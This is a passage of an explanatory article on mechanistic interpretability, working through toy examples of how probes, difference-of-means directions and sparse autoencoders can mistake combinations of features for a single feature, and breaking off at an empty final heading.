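# Telling a true feature from a combination of other features in a neural network's activations

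## Features as directions in a network's activations

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, often billions of them, come from training, in which a computer runs the program on many examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Because no programmer chose these numbers, a trained network can work well without anyone knowing how. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the values the network computes as it runs. They often find a pattern in these values that seems to encode one concept, such as a language or a mood. The network may carry a separate quantity for that concept, or the pattern may be a blend of the patterns for a few other concepts that together happen to track it, and measurements can be identical in the two cases.

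### The activation vector

A language model (a network that predicts text) splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector and written h. The length of this vector is fixed for a given model. It ranges from 768 to 4,096 numbers in the seven models that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) studied in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*.

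Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Mathematicians likewise treat a list of 4,096 numbers as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper. A direction in this space specifies how much to raise or lower each number in the list.

In many layers, each entry of an activation vector is the output of one unit, or neuron. Some neurons have a plain meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes neurons in the middle layers of language models that respond to French text, and others that respond to program code. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned from reading single entries to looking for directions that run across many entries.

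### A sum of features

A feature, for now, is a property of the input whose value the activations carry, though researchers disagree about what deserves the name. Shi and colleagues give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Each feature has a value for the text at hand (say 1 if the text is in French and 0 if not, or something in between) and a feature direction, w, which stays the same for every text. The activation vector is then a sum:

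h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Suppose h has two entries, "is a question" has the direction (2, 1), and "is about dogs" has the direction (−1, 2). A question about dogs gets the vector (1, 3), and a question that touches on dogs half as much gets (1.5, 2).

To get a feature's value back out, a researcher projects h onto a direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is the readout. For the question about dogs, the readout along (2, 1) is 2 + 3 = 5. For a question about something else, whose vector is just (2, 1), it is 4 + 1 = 5 again. Dogs make no difference, because the two directions stand at right angles. (Researchers usually scale the direction to length 1 first, so that readouts along different directions are comparable.)

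The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks represent features as directions. Its best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds a reason to expect it. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

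The evidence is more mixed than the king-and-queen example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. It also lists known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some language models place around a circle that no single direction can capture. The claim that every feature is a direction therefore looks false. Many examples, including a shift from English to French, support the weaker claim that some features are directions, which is hard to refute.

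### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but language covers far more subjects than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five made-up features of unequal importance into two numbers and then rebuild all five. When every feature was active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Without a final step that turns negative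 numbers into zero, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in a plane that shows why rarity should help. The three directions have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readouts along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, the part of a readout that comes from features other than the intended one. Setting negative readouts to zero removes the interference and recovers the feature values exactly. If all three features are active with value 1, the directions cancel and h is zero, as it is for a text with none of the features, so no method of reading h could distinguish the two texts. The arrangement therefore works only if features are seldom active together.

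Unlike a plane, a space with many dimensions holds an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that, if a simple projection must be able to read the features, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A layer can thus hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions, if each text uses few of them. The proof also distinguishes the direction that the network adds for a feature from the direction that best reads the feature back, which can be different. The best reading direction for "cat" is at right angles to what the network adds for "happy", even if the directions added for "cat" and "happy" overlap.

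Elhage and colleagues themselves were unsure how far all this holds for full-sized networks, calling it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How researchers find directions

The experimenters could look up the feature directions in the small networks above, but researchers studying a real network have to estimate them from its activations.

A linear probe is a simple predictor trained on labelled activations. The researcher collects activation vectors from texts with and without some property, then fits one weight for each entry of the vector so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The weights form a direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) fits French-versus-English probes at every layer, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which property the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues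 describe an experiment on a network trained on records of Othello board games. Probes for "black piece or white piece" were right 62 to 75% of the time, and probes for "my piece or your piece" were right 99% of the time.

The difference-of-means direction, which takes even less work to find, is the average activation vector over texts that have the property minus the average over texts that lack it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for example, applies this method to valid and invalid arguments, and to plausible and implausible ones. Researchers often then add such a direction to the activations during a run to push the model's output towards the concept. They call this steering, and it is one kind of intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations during a run.

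A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set, the dictionary. Each of its units, called a latent, has one direction and an activation value, which is the amount of that direction in the sum. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many latents at once. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) uses a dictionary of 114,688 latents for vectors of 3,584 numbers, with about 219 to 301 latents active on an average input (researchers call this average L0). Sparse autoencoders are widely used, and Google researchers have published ready-made ones for every layer of their Gemma 3 models, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Whether a latent matches a feature of the network is an open question in each case.

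### French cooking

All of these methods give the researcher a direction that seems to encode a concept, but none of them establishes that the network has a feature for that concept. Elhage and colleagues touch on the problem when they try to define a feature. They write that cat and car are two features, while cat+car seems to be a mixture of features. They offer this as an intuition, which is little help in judging a direction when nobody knows which features it might combine.

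A toy network has features for two yes/no properties, f and c. The value of f is 1 if the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and the value of c is 1 if the text is about cooking and 0 otherwise. A researcher has found a candidate direction for "French cooking". The directions e₁, e₂ and e₃ each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

On the mixture account, the network has the two features and nothing else:

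h = f e₁ + c e₂

On the separate-feature account, it also has a third feature, which is active only when both properties hold:

h = f e₁ + c e₂ + (f and c) e₃

The candidate is the direction halfway between French and cooking, (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Dividing by √2 gives it a length of 1. Each of the two features contributes 1/√2, or about 0.71, to the readout.

| Text | f | c | h, mixture account | h, separate-feature account | Readout along (e₁ + e₂)/√2 |
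|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 1 | 0 | e₁ | e₁ | 0.71 |
| Cooking only | 0 | 1 | e₂ | e₂ | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | e₁ + e₂ | e₁ + e₂ + e₃ | 1.41 |

A detector that flags every text scoring above 1.06, halfway between 0.71 and 1.41, picks out exactly the texts that are both in French and about cooking, even though on the mixture account there is no French-cooking feature for it to detect.

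A researcher could easily find this direction by the usual method of taking a difference of means. Suppose the mixture account is true and the four sorts of text are equally common. The average vector is e₁ + e₂ for French cooking texts and ⅓(e₁ + e₂) for the other three sorts combined. The difference is ⅔(e₁ + e₂), which points exactly along the candidate direction.

The last column is also the same on both accounts, since e₃ is perpendicular to the candidate and adds nothing to the projection. A perfect detection score therefore can't show which account is correct. The accounts differ only along e₃, where the readout for "both" is 1 if the third feature exists and 0 if it does not. A researcher can measure this directly in a toy network, but in a real one nobody knows in advance which direction e₃ would be.

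A detector built on a mixture fails when one of the component features appears without the other. If feature values can vary in strength, a heavily French text with f = 1.6 and no food in it scores 1.13 and triggers the detector. Editing along the mixture also changes several things at once. Someone who adds it to the activations for an English recipe to make the ingredients more French also pushes the text into the French language.

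Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found a failure similar to the detector's when they trained linear and non-linear probes to predict learners' language proficiency from essays in nine collections, covering seven languages. On new essays from the same collections, the probes' average agreement with the official grades was 0.587, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On essays from a collection left out of training, it was 0.379, just 0.043 better than a crude predictor that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words. The researchers' explanation is that the probes had learned each collection's topic, language, task type and grading practices, which were all correlated with proficiency in the training data. The drop fits this explanation well but doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

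In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to split up a difference-of-means direction between medical research texts and general instructions. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on differences between individual activation vectors from the two sets. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, they kept four parts: cell signalling, medical treatment, discussion of research studies, and disease. Steering with the whole direction pushed some answers towards one subject and some towards another, while each part had a more consistent effect. Some of that consistency comes from selection, since the researchers had language models pick out the clearest parts. They present the result as an existence proof, and claim only that the parts have distinguishable effects on the output, not that they are at right angles.

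Side effects also vary with the steering method. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), one method of steering a Llama model away from one kind of made-up statement reduced another kind, while a second method made it worse.

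## What counts as a feature in its own right

The French cooking example listed the features of a toy network. To do the same for a trained network, a researcher has to decide what counts as a feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of one.

Some of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use the word for single neurons, for directions, and for components of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes between a feature as content, which is what the activations are about, such as a text's being in French, and a feature as vehicle, which is whatever inside the network carries that information,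 such as a direction. The activations can carry both the language and the subject of a text even if no single vehicle carries the pair.

The rest of the disagreement is about which criterion defines a feature. A feature might be a property that a person can name, an element of the sparsest description of the activations, a part that nobody can split further, or a variable that later layers read. These four criteria identify different features even in very small examples.

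### A property that a person can name

Under the loosest criterion, a feature is any property that a person can name and that the activations track. Researchers apply this criterion when they read the texts that most strongly activate a latent and label it "Arabic". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats such a label as a hypothesis that researchers can test on new examples and on hard negatives (texts that resemble the examples but lack the property). The test has to suit the label. A latent for a grammatical pattern should still activate when researchers swap in other words, but a latent for one particular word need not.

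"French cooking" would pass this kind of test in the toy network whether or not the third feature existed. Names also vary in how specific they are. "Dog" and "greyhound" are both good names, so we can't tell from the names whether a network has one quantity for dogs or a separate one for each breed.

The criterion is too strict as well as too loose. A network that predicts how proteins fold could rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has described. A network might also keep a running count partway through a calculation, as a program does in a loop, and the count would match no property of the text.

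A good interpretability score is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting values.

### The sparsest description

Another criterion does not rely on human vocabulary. It defines the features as the elements of the dictionary that can rebuild all of a layer's activation vectors with the fewest active directions per input. Training a sparse autoencoder is an approximate way to search for that dictionary.

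Suppose a layer encodes coloured shapes, which are either blue or red and either square or circular. Blue, red, square and circle have the directions e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so a blue square has the vector e₁ + e₃. Two dictionaries can rebuild every vector exactly:

| | Factored dictionary | Composed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | blue, red, square, circle | blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle |
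| Active for a blue square | blue at 1, square at 1 | blue square at 1.41 |
| Active elements per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activation values | 2 | 1.41 |

The value is 1.41 because each composed direction, such as (e₁ + e₃)/√2, also has length 1. The composed dictionary is sparser on both counts and no larger, so a sparse autoencoder with four latents should learn "blue square" and the other three colour-shape combinations. Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty won't help, because the composed dictionary has no disadvantage that a weaker penalty would reveal. If the rest of the network uses colour and shape separately, the autoencoder has learned combinations of the network's features.

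Sparsity also needs a limit on the size of the dictionary. Without one, the sparsest description gives every input its own element, which explains nothing. Researchers can instead look for the shortest total description, counting the dictionary itself. With ten colours and ten shapes, the factored dictionary has 20 elements and the composed one has 100, so the factored one might give a shorter total description. But the result depends on how the researcher weighs a larger dictionary against fewer active elements.

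### A part that cannot be split

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) start with a group of dimensions that might belong together, such as the plane in which the days of the week form a circle, and ask whether it can be split into simpler features.

In their definition, a feature is a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set, and the feature is active on that set. It is reducible if somebody can rotate and shift the space so that the list splits into two shorter lists, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

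- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude are the paper's example. Places have both, but the two values describe different things.
- **Mixture:** a and b are never active together. The example is breed of dog, with one dimension for each breed and only one of them nonzero for any dog.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. ("Mixture" here has its statistical meaning, a blend of two distributions, and not a weighted sum of directions.)

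Real activations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information is how much, in bits, knowing one quantity tells you about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that lie close to zero along some direction. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

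Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by separability and mixture. The clusters for weekdays, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. The weekday plane scored 0.95 bits for separability and 47.5% for mixture. On artificial data, a feature built to be reducible scored 0.37 bits and 64%, and one built to be irreducible scored 2.68 bits and 18%. The weekdays lie between the two, so irreducibility is a matter of degree here. Engels and colleagues call the degree "possibly subjective".

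A one-dimensional feature can't be rotated and split into smaller parts, so the definition counts every such feature as irreducible. To apply the definition to a candidate direction, a researcher has to look at a larger space that contains it, such as the plane spanned by the French and cooking directions. If language and subject are independent in the texts, that plane splits into a French feature and a cooking feature.

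The coloured shapes are a harder case. If colour is on one axis, with blue at +1 and red at −1, and shape is on another, with square at +1 and circle at −1, the four objects sit at the corners of a square. If they are equally common, colour and shape are independent, so the plane is separable into colour and shape. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, blue squares and red circles lie on one new axis, and blue circles and red squares lie on the other. Every object then has a nonzero value on exactly one axis, so the plane also splits into two parts that never occur together. By the definition, the plane is reducible, but both the factored split and something close to the composed one are permitted.

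The result also depends on the data. Suppose half of the objects are blue and half are red, with 90% of the blue ones square and 90% of the red ones circular. Colour and shape then share about 0.53 bits of information, so they no longer count as separable, but the split into parts that never occur together still works. This shifts the result towards treating "blue square" as a feature, even though the network is unchanged.

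### A variable that later layers read

The remaining criterion is based on a graph of the network's computation across layers, with a node for each feature and a line wherever one feature helps to compute another. By this criterion, the network's features are the ones that make the graph simplest, with few lines and separate modules for separate jobs.

Suppose a neuron in the layer after the one that represents the coloured shapes subtracts the readout for red from the readout for blue, so its output depends only on colour. Another neuron adds the readouts for blue and square and responds only when the sum exceeds 1.5, so it detects blue squares. Both neurons could receive the same activation vectors, so studying those vectors can't reveal which of the two neurons the network contains.

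*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. According to the survey, a structure that meets this definition may be only one of many representations of the concept in the network. Claims of causal relevance can also be weak or strong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* distinguishes three claims that each need a different test: that a feature predicts the sentiment of a text, that a researcher can use it to steer sentiment, and that the network itself uses it to decide sentiment.

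There is some evidence of the strong sort for the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues gave two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and the models completed 31 and 29 of 49 correctly. They then moved the activations for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire output did. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but the model got only 8 of the 49 right, when guessing would get about 7. Its circle ranks high on the statistical measures, but there is no sign that the model uses it for this kind of arithmetic.

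In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a definition based on use. A subspace would count as a feature if copying its contents from one prompt to another always transferred the answer too. They decided against it as their main definition because it requires a particular set of prompts, so it can't guide a search for unknown features.

Judging features by use also makes the distinction between a mixture and a feature in its own right less clear. If French cooking is a mixture, the layer has no third direction, e₃, for it. A later neuron could still add the French and cooking readouts and respond only when the sum exceeds 1.5. The network would then use French cooking as a single variable, even though its direction in this layer is the sum of two others.

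### Animals and attributes

In a larger thought experiment, a language model has directions for 1,000 animals, all in a 50-dimensional space. Fifty directions for attributes, such as furriness, size and tail length, span the same space. Every animal direction, including the one for elephants, is therefore a weighted sum of attribute directions, with weights of around 1/√50, or 0.14.

Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes. One of these links furry animals to allergies, and another uses the same "size" attribute for animals, houses and economies. If a feature is any variable that later layers read, then both the animals and the attributes count, and the model has 1,050 features here.

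No dictionary can have all 1,050 as elements with the right values. The animals alone already add up to the whole activation vector, and so do the attributes:

h = (sum over the 1,000 animals) = (sum over the 50 attributes)

Adding the two sums gives 2h. Halving every value fixes the total, but then none of the values matches what the circuits read. The circuit for elephant facts would appear to get half its input from "elephant" and the other half from 50 attributes, and the circuit for size would appear to depend on 1,000 animals. Using only one of the two sets makes one group of circuits easy to follow and the other hard. So each feature can be a direction that a simple projection reads even when the activations are not a sum of all the features, which makes the sum in the first section an extra assumption.

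Critics of the example object that such a model has no real concept of an elephant. If the model represents an elephant only as a set of attributes, it can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. A real elephant feature would need its own component, a sort of label that stays the same when the elephant is small, pink or missing its trunk. One critic also imagined training the model further to record that elephants score well in Scrabble. New circuits would read "grey, big, … and high-scoring" while old ones still read "grey, big, …", and nothing would connect the two.

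Defenders answer that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant", which changes the elephant readout by only about 0.14. They also point out that further training can shift a direction slightly in any network, whether or not it labels the animals it represents. They think the original difficulty would remain even if each animal had a label in 50 extra dimensions, since different circuits would still read the same activations in different terms.

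The critics seem right that "elephant" can't vary freely in this model, but a circuit could still read it. "Elephant" could therefore fail the critics' test for a feature, which is independence, and still pass the other side's, which is having a function in the network.

A text about one elephant can be described with one animal feature or with dozens of attribute features, so sparsity favours the animal features. The irreducibility test would probably favour neither set. Size, furriness and tail length are correlated across animals, and 1,000 animals won't generally lie along 50 axes with only one axis active at a time. The test might well count the whole 50-dimensional space as one irreducible feature.

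### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025, a group of interpretability researchers turned cases like the coloured shapes into a general argument against studying layers in isolation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding a network means finding the features of the model, which are the variables that its own computations use.
2. A method that decomposes one layer in isolation has only the statistics of that layer's activations to work with.
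3. Those statistics contain patterns that the network doesn't use.
4. The same statistics are compatible with several different ways of using the activations.
5. Such a method is therefore likely to find features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure well, and not features of the model.

Premise 3 is based on the fact that activations are transformed inputs, so they can contain patterns from the data that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. If every pair in the data falls on some complicated curve, the curve will also appear in the activations, and a researcher may mistake it for something the network uses.

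The coloured shapes support premise 4, and so does a curve that winds through ten dimensions. A sparse autoencoder might represent the curve with 500 directions, one for each short stretch. The network might use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and very closely in the few places that matter to later layers. The curve itself doesn't show where those places are. A layer can also produce directions as a by-product of its arithmetic. For example, ten neurons might jointly approximate x², while later layers use only their combined result.

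The premises strongly support the claim that we can't confirm something is a feature of the model from a single layer's activations alone. The step to "likely" is weaker, because it depends on how often real networks resemble these examples, which are all invented. The argument's proponents accept that it is not conclusive.

Several researchers replied that interventions can show whether a direction is a true feature: one changes the activations along the direction, or removes it, and checks whether the output changes as expected. The proponents doubt that anyone knows exactly what to expect. A candidate at a small angle to a real feature would also have nearly the right effect. If the cosine of the angle is 0.9, adding one unit of the candidate adds 0.9 units along the feature. They also consider the reply a concession, because a researcher who needs the rest of the network to decide which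 directions are features is no longer studying the layer in isolation.

Others questioned whether the difference matters. A researcher who finds "red square" and "red circle" can add up their effects on later layers to recover the effect of "red". Knowing which concepts a network represents, even without knowing how it combines them, would already be a big advance. The proponents answered that the same defence would work for single neurons. Every feature is some combination of neurons, and nobody thinks a list of neurons explains a network. In their view, the whole task is to work out which combinations the network uses. This answer goes a little too far, since "red square" means something to a human reader and most neurons don't. But it holds for anyone who wants to know how the network computes its output.

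A further reply concerns the coloured shapes themselves, where only one colour and one shape are active at a time. Suppose an input instead has three active features from one set of 100 and three from another. The factored dictionary needs 3 + 3 = 6 active elements. If a composed element is active whenever both its parts are, the composed dictionary needs 3 × 3 = 9. It also has 10,000 elements, against 200 for the factored one. A well-tuned sparse autoencoder should then find the factored features. (The count depends on that condition. A cleverer code could match the features up in three pairs and use only three composed elements, though the pairing would be arbitrary.)

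Proponents of the argument accept the counting, and never claimed that sparse autoencoders find only composed features. They answer that the network doesn't have to use the sparsest description. Later layers might use the composed features, even where these are less sparse, because that makes the next step of the computation easier. Sparsity can be a reasonable guess about how networks organise their activations, but one layer's activations can't confirm it.

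### Six levels of claim

Much of this dispute arises because people use the same words for claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The last column of the table below applies each level to French cooking in the toy network. It assumes that the mixture account is right, that the four sorts of text are equally common, and that later layers read French and cooking separately.

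| Level | What it claims | French cooking as a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature's value from h better than a predictor that ignores h | True |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the value to a stated accuracy | True for a projection with a threshold; a plain weighted sum captures two thirds of the variance |
| L3, identification | Samples of h reveal the feature direction itself, up to order, sign and scale | False: the directions that generate h are French and cooking |
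| L4, functional substitution | Replacing h with its rebuilt version preserves the network's behaviour | True of any dictionary that rebuilds h exactly, with or without French cooking in it |
| L5, causal deployment | An intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | False: behaviour changes, but through French and cooking separately |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts what happens in new situations that nobody used to fit it | False: the detector also fires on a heavily French text with no food in it |

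Meeting one level doesn't guarantee meeting the ones below it. Shi and colleagues stress, for instance, that a decoder may read a feature's value perfectly (L2) even though the activations don't determine the dictionary (L3).

L2 also depends heavily on the type of decoder. One example stores two yes/no features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, with each active independently on a small share p of inputs. A decoder that takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ is wrong only when both are active, so it leaves p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 1% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder leaves half of it unexplained, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

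The claim that something is a true feature is at a different level under each criterion. If a feature only has to be a nameable property, the claim is at L1, or at L2 if the readout must also be accurate. If a feature has to belong to the sparsest description, the claim is at L3, provided that the sparsest dictionary is the one that generated the activations and no other is equally good. A uniqueness theorem guarantees this under certain conditions. Irreducibility has no level of its own. It is relevant to L3, but it concerns whether a whole subspace is a single unit and doesn't settle which directions within it are features. Engels and colleagues needed interventions to move their claim about the weekday circle towards L5.

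If a feature is a variable that later layers read, calling something a feature requires at least L5. Calling it one of the units in which the network computes requires L6, because a neighbouring direction can produce similar effects in the experiments already run. By that standard, "elephant" and "size" could both be true features of the imagined language model, although no single dictionary gives both their correct values.

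## Why a direction estimated from data mixes in other features

Applying any of these criteria requires a direction, which researchers must estimate in a trained network, usually as a difference of means or the weights of a linear probe. Both methods mix in neighbours, which are features whose directions overlap with the one under study or which tend to occur together with it. A difference of means adds neighbours to the estimate and a probe subtracts them, so either estimate may differ from the direction the network itself adds to represent the concept.

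### What a readout contains

In a real layer the features rarely account for everything, so the activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + ξ, where ξ stands for whatever they leave unexplained. To read feature 1, a researcher projects h onto some direction v. Shi and colleagues split the result into three terms:

v·h = (v·w₁) f₁ + Σ (v·wⱼ) fⱼ + v·ξ

The dot stands for a projection, and the sum runs over every feature except the first. The first term is the intended signal, the sum is the interference, and the last term is noise. Each feature in the sum contributes its overlap with v times its value on the text, so it adds no interference if it is absent from the text or if its direction is at right angles to v.

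Take a layer with two features. The value f₁ is 1 if the text is a recipe, and f₂ is 1 if the text mentions quantities. Their directions both have length 1 and overlap by 0.6:

w₁ = (1, 0)  w₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Reading along w₁ gives f₁ + 0.6 f₂, where f₁ represents recipes and f₂ represents quantities. A recipe without quantities scores 1, and a company's accounts score 0.6 because they are full of quantities, even though they aren't a recipe.

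Most overlaps in a real layer are probably much smaller than that. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on the total overlap between directions, which implies that 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.015. With overlaps of that size, 100 other features active with value 1 and contributing with random signs produce interference of about 0.15, which is small next to a signal of 1. A few close neighbours can easily cause more interference than all the distant ones together.

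### Reading a feature and adding it

The interference from f₂ vanishes if v is perpendicular to w₂. The direction (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to w₂, since its projection onto w₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Its projection onto w₁ is 1, so the readout is exactly f₁. But the cosine between (1, −0.75) and w₁ is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees, so the best direction for reading "recipe" differs from the direction the network adds for it, as in Garg and colleagues' example of "cat" and "happy".

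It matters which of the two directions a researcher uses for steering. The exact probe can be rewritten as

(1, −0.75) = 1.56 w₁ − 0.94 w₂

so adding it to the activations raises "recipe" by 1.56 and lowers "quantities" by 0.94. A perfect detector for recipes would be a poor tool for making a text more like a recipe.

Cancelling a neighbour also amplifies the noise. The exact probe has length 1.25, so its noise term is 1.25 times as large as it would be along w₁. For two directions with an overlap of 0.95, the factor would be 3.2.

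### What a difference of means adds

The average activation vector over a group of texts is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's average value in the group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the difference of means, d:

d = Σ (E[fⱼ | concept] − E[fⱼ | no concept]) wⱼ

Here E[fⱼ | concept] is the average value of feature j over texts that have the concept, and the sum now includes the concept's own feature. The formula assumes that ξ has the same average in both groups. A feature drops out if it is equally common in both groups and stays in if it is more common in one, regardless of how much its direction overlaps with w₁.

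Suppose 80% of recipes mention quantities and 20% of other texts do. Then

d = w₁ + (0.8 − 0.2) w₂ = (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48)

This direction has a cosine of 0.94 with w₁, which most people would call a close match, and 0.83 with w₂. When the direction is scaled to length 1, the readout along it is 0.94 f₁ + 0.83 f₂, so it responds to quantities almost as strongly as to recipes.

The next table compares the three directions, all scaled to length 1 so that noise affects them equally.

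| Direction | Cosine with w₁ | Readout | Recipe without quantities | Quantities without recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature direction, (1, 0) | 1 | f₁ + 0.6 f₂ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Exact probe, (1, −0.75) | 0.8 | 0.8 f₁ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Difference of means, (1.36, 0.48) | 0.94 | 0.94 f₁ + 0.83 f₂ | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Without noise, a suitable threshold on any of the three separates recipes from everything else. But the gap between the last two columns is 0.8 for the exact probe and only 0.11 for the difference of means, so a little noise would stop the difference of means from reliably separating accounts from recipes.

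A researcher can remove the bias by choosing texts in which quantities are equally common in both groups, and d is then exactly w₁. This works only for neighbouring features that the researcher has thought of, and it needs texts that have one property without the other. If every recipe in the data mentions quantities and no other text does, then d = w₁ + w₂, and no method can separate the two features using those texts or more of the same kind.

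### What a trained probe subtracts

The simplest linear probe is a least-squares regression, which picks the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. The solution is

v = Σₕ⁻¹ c

where Σₕ is the covariance matrix of the activations (a table of how the entries vary together) and c lists the covariance of each entry with the label. For a yes/no label, c points in the same direction as the difference of means. A least-squares probe is therefore the difference of means with a correction, and the correction shrinks the directions in which the activations vary a lot. In the recipe example, if half of the texts are recipes, it turns (1.36, 0.48) into exactly (1, −0.75).

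That result holds only without noise. If each of the two entries has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the least-squares probe points along (1, 0), and its output again includes 0.6 units of f₂ for every unit of f₁. More noise turns the probe further towards the difference of means. Researchers often penalise large weights when training probes, which has the same effect. In practice, then, a probe usually removes only part of the contribution from neighbouring features.

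The probe also cancels interference only from neighbouring features that vary in its training data. If none of the training texts mention quantities, nothing in the data pushes the weights away from w₁, and the interference appears only when somebody runs the probe on new texts that do mention them.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they trained linear models to predict what a person was seeing or doing from brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains why large weights in these models are not a reliable map of the brain areas involved. The weights are a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements. A map should instead show the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the measurements. In a neural network, a probe is a filter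 and a feature direction is a pattern.

*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes how decoders assign weight to brain sources with no relevant signal to cancel noise that those sources share with others. The same thing happens in the recipe example, where the network adds nothing to the second entry for a recipe, but the exact probe gives that entry a weight of −0.75.

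Haufe and colleagues' correction converts filters into patterns:

A = Σₕ V Σₛ⁻¹

The columns of V are the probes, Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the targets they predict, and the columns of A are the patterns. With a single target, Σₛ is a number, and researchers often leave it out. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses a = Σₕ v.

Applying the single-target version of the correction to the exact recipe probe gives (0.34, 0.12), which points along the difference of means, (1.36, 0.48), rather than along w₁. This happens with every least-squares probe, because multiplying Σₕ⁻¹ c by Σₕ gives back c. The corrected direction shows which entries vary with the label, but it also brings back the correlated neighbour that the probe had removed. It is therefore no better than a difference of means as evidence of a separate feature.

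If the researcher trains a probe for each of the two features, the full correction recovers w₁ and w₂ exactly, because Σₛ⁻¹ accounts for how often recipes and quantities occur together. But training the second probe requires labels for quantities, so the researcher must already suspect that the quantity feature is mixed into the recipe direction.

### When a linear probe misses a feature

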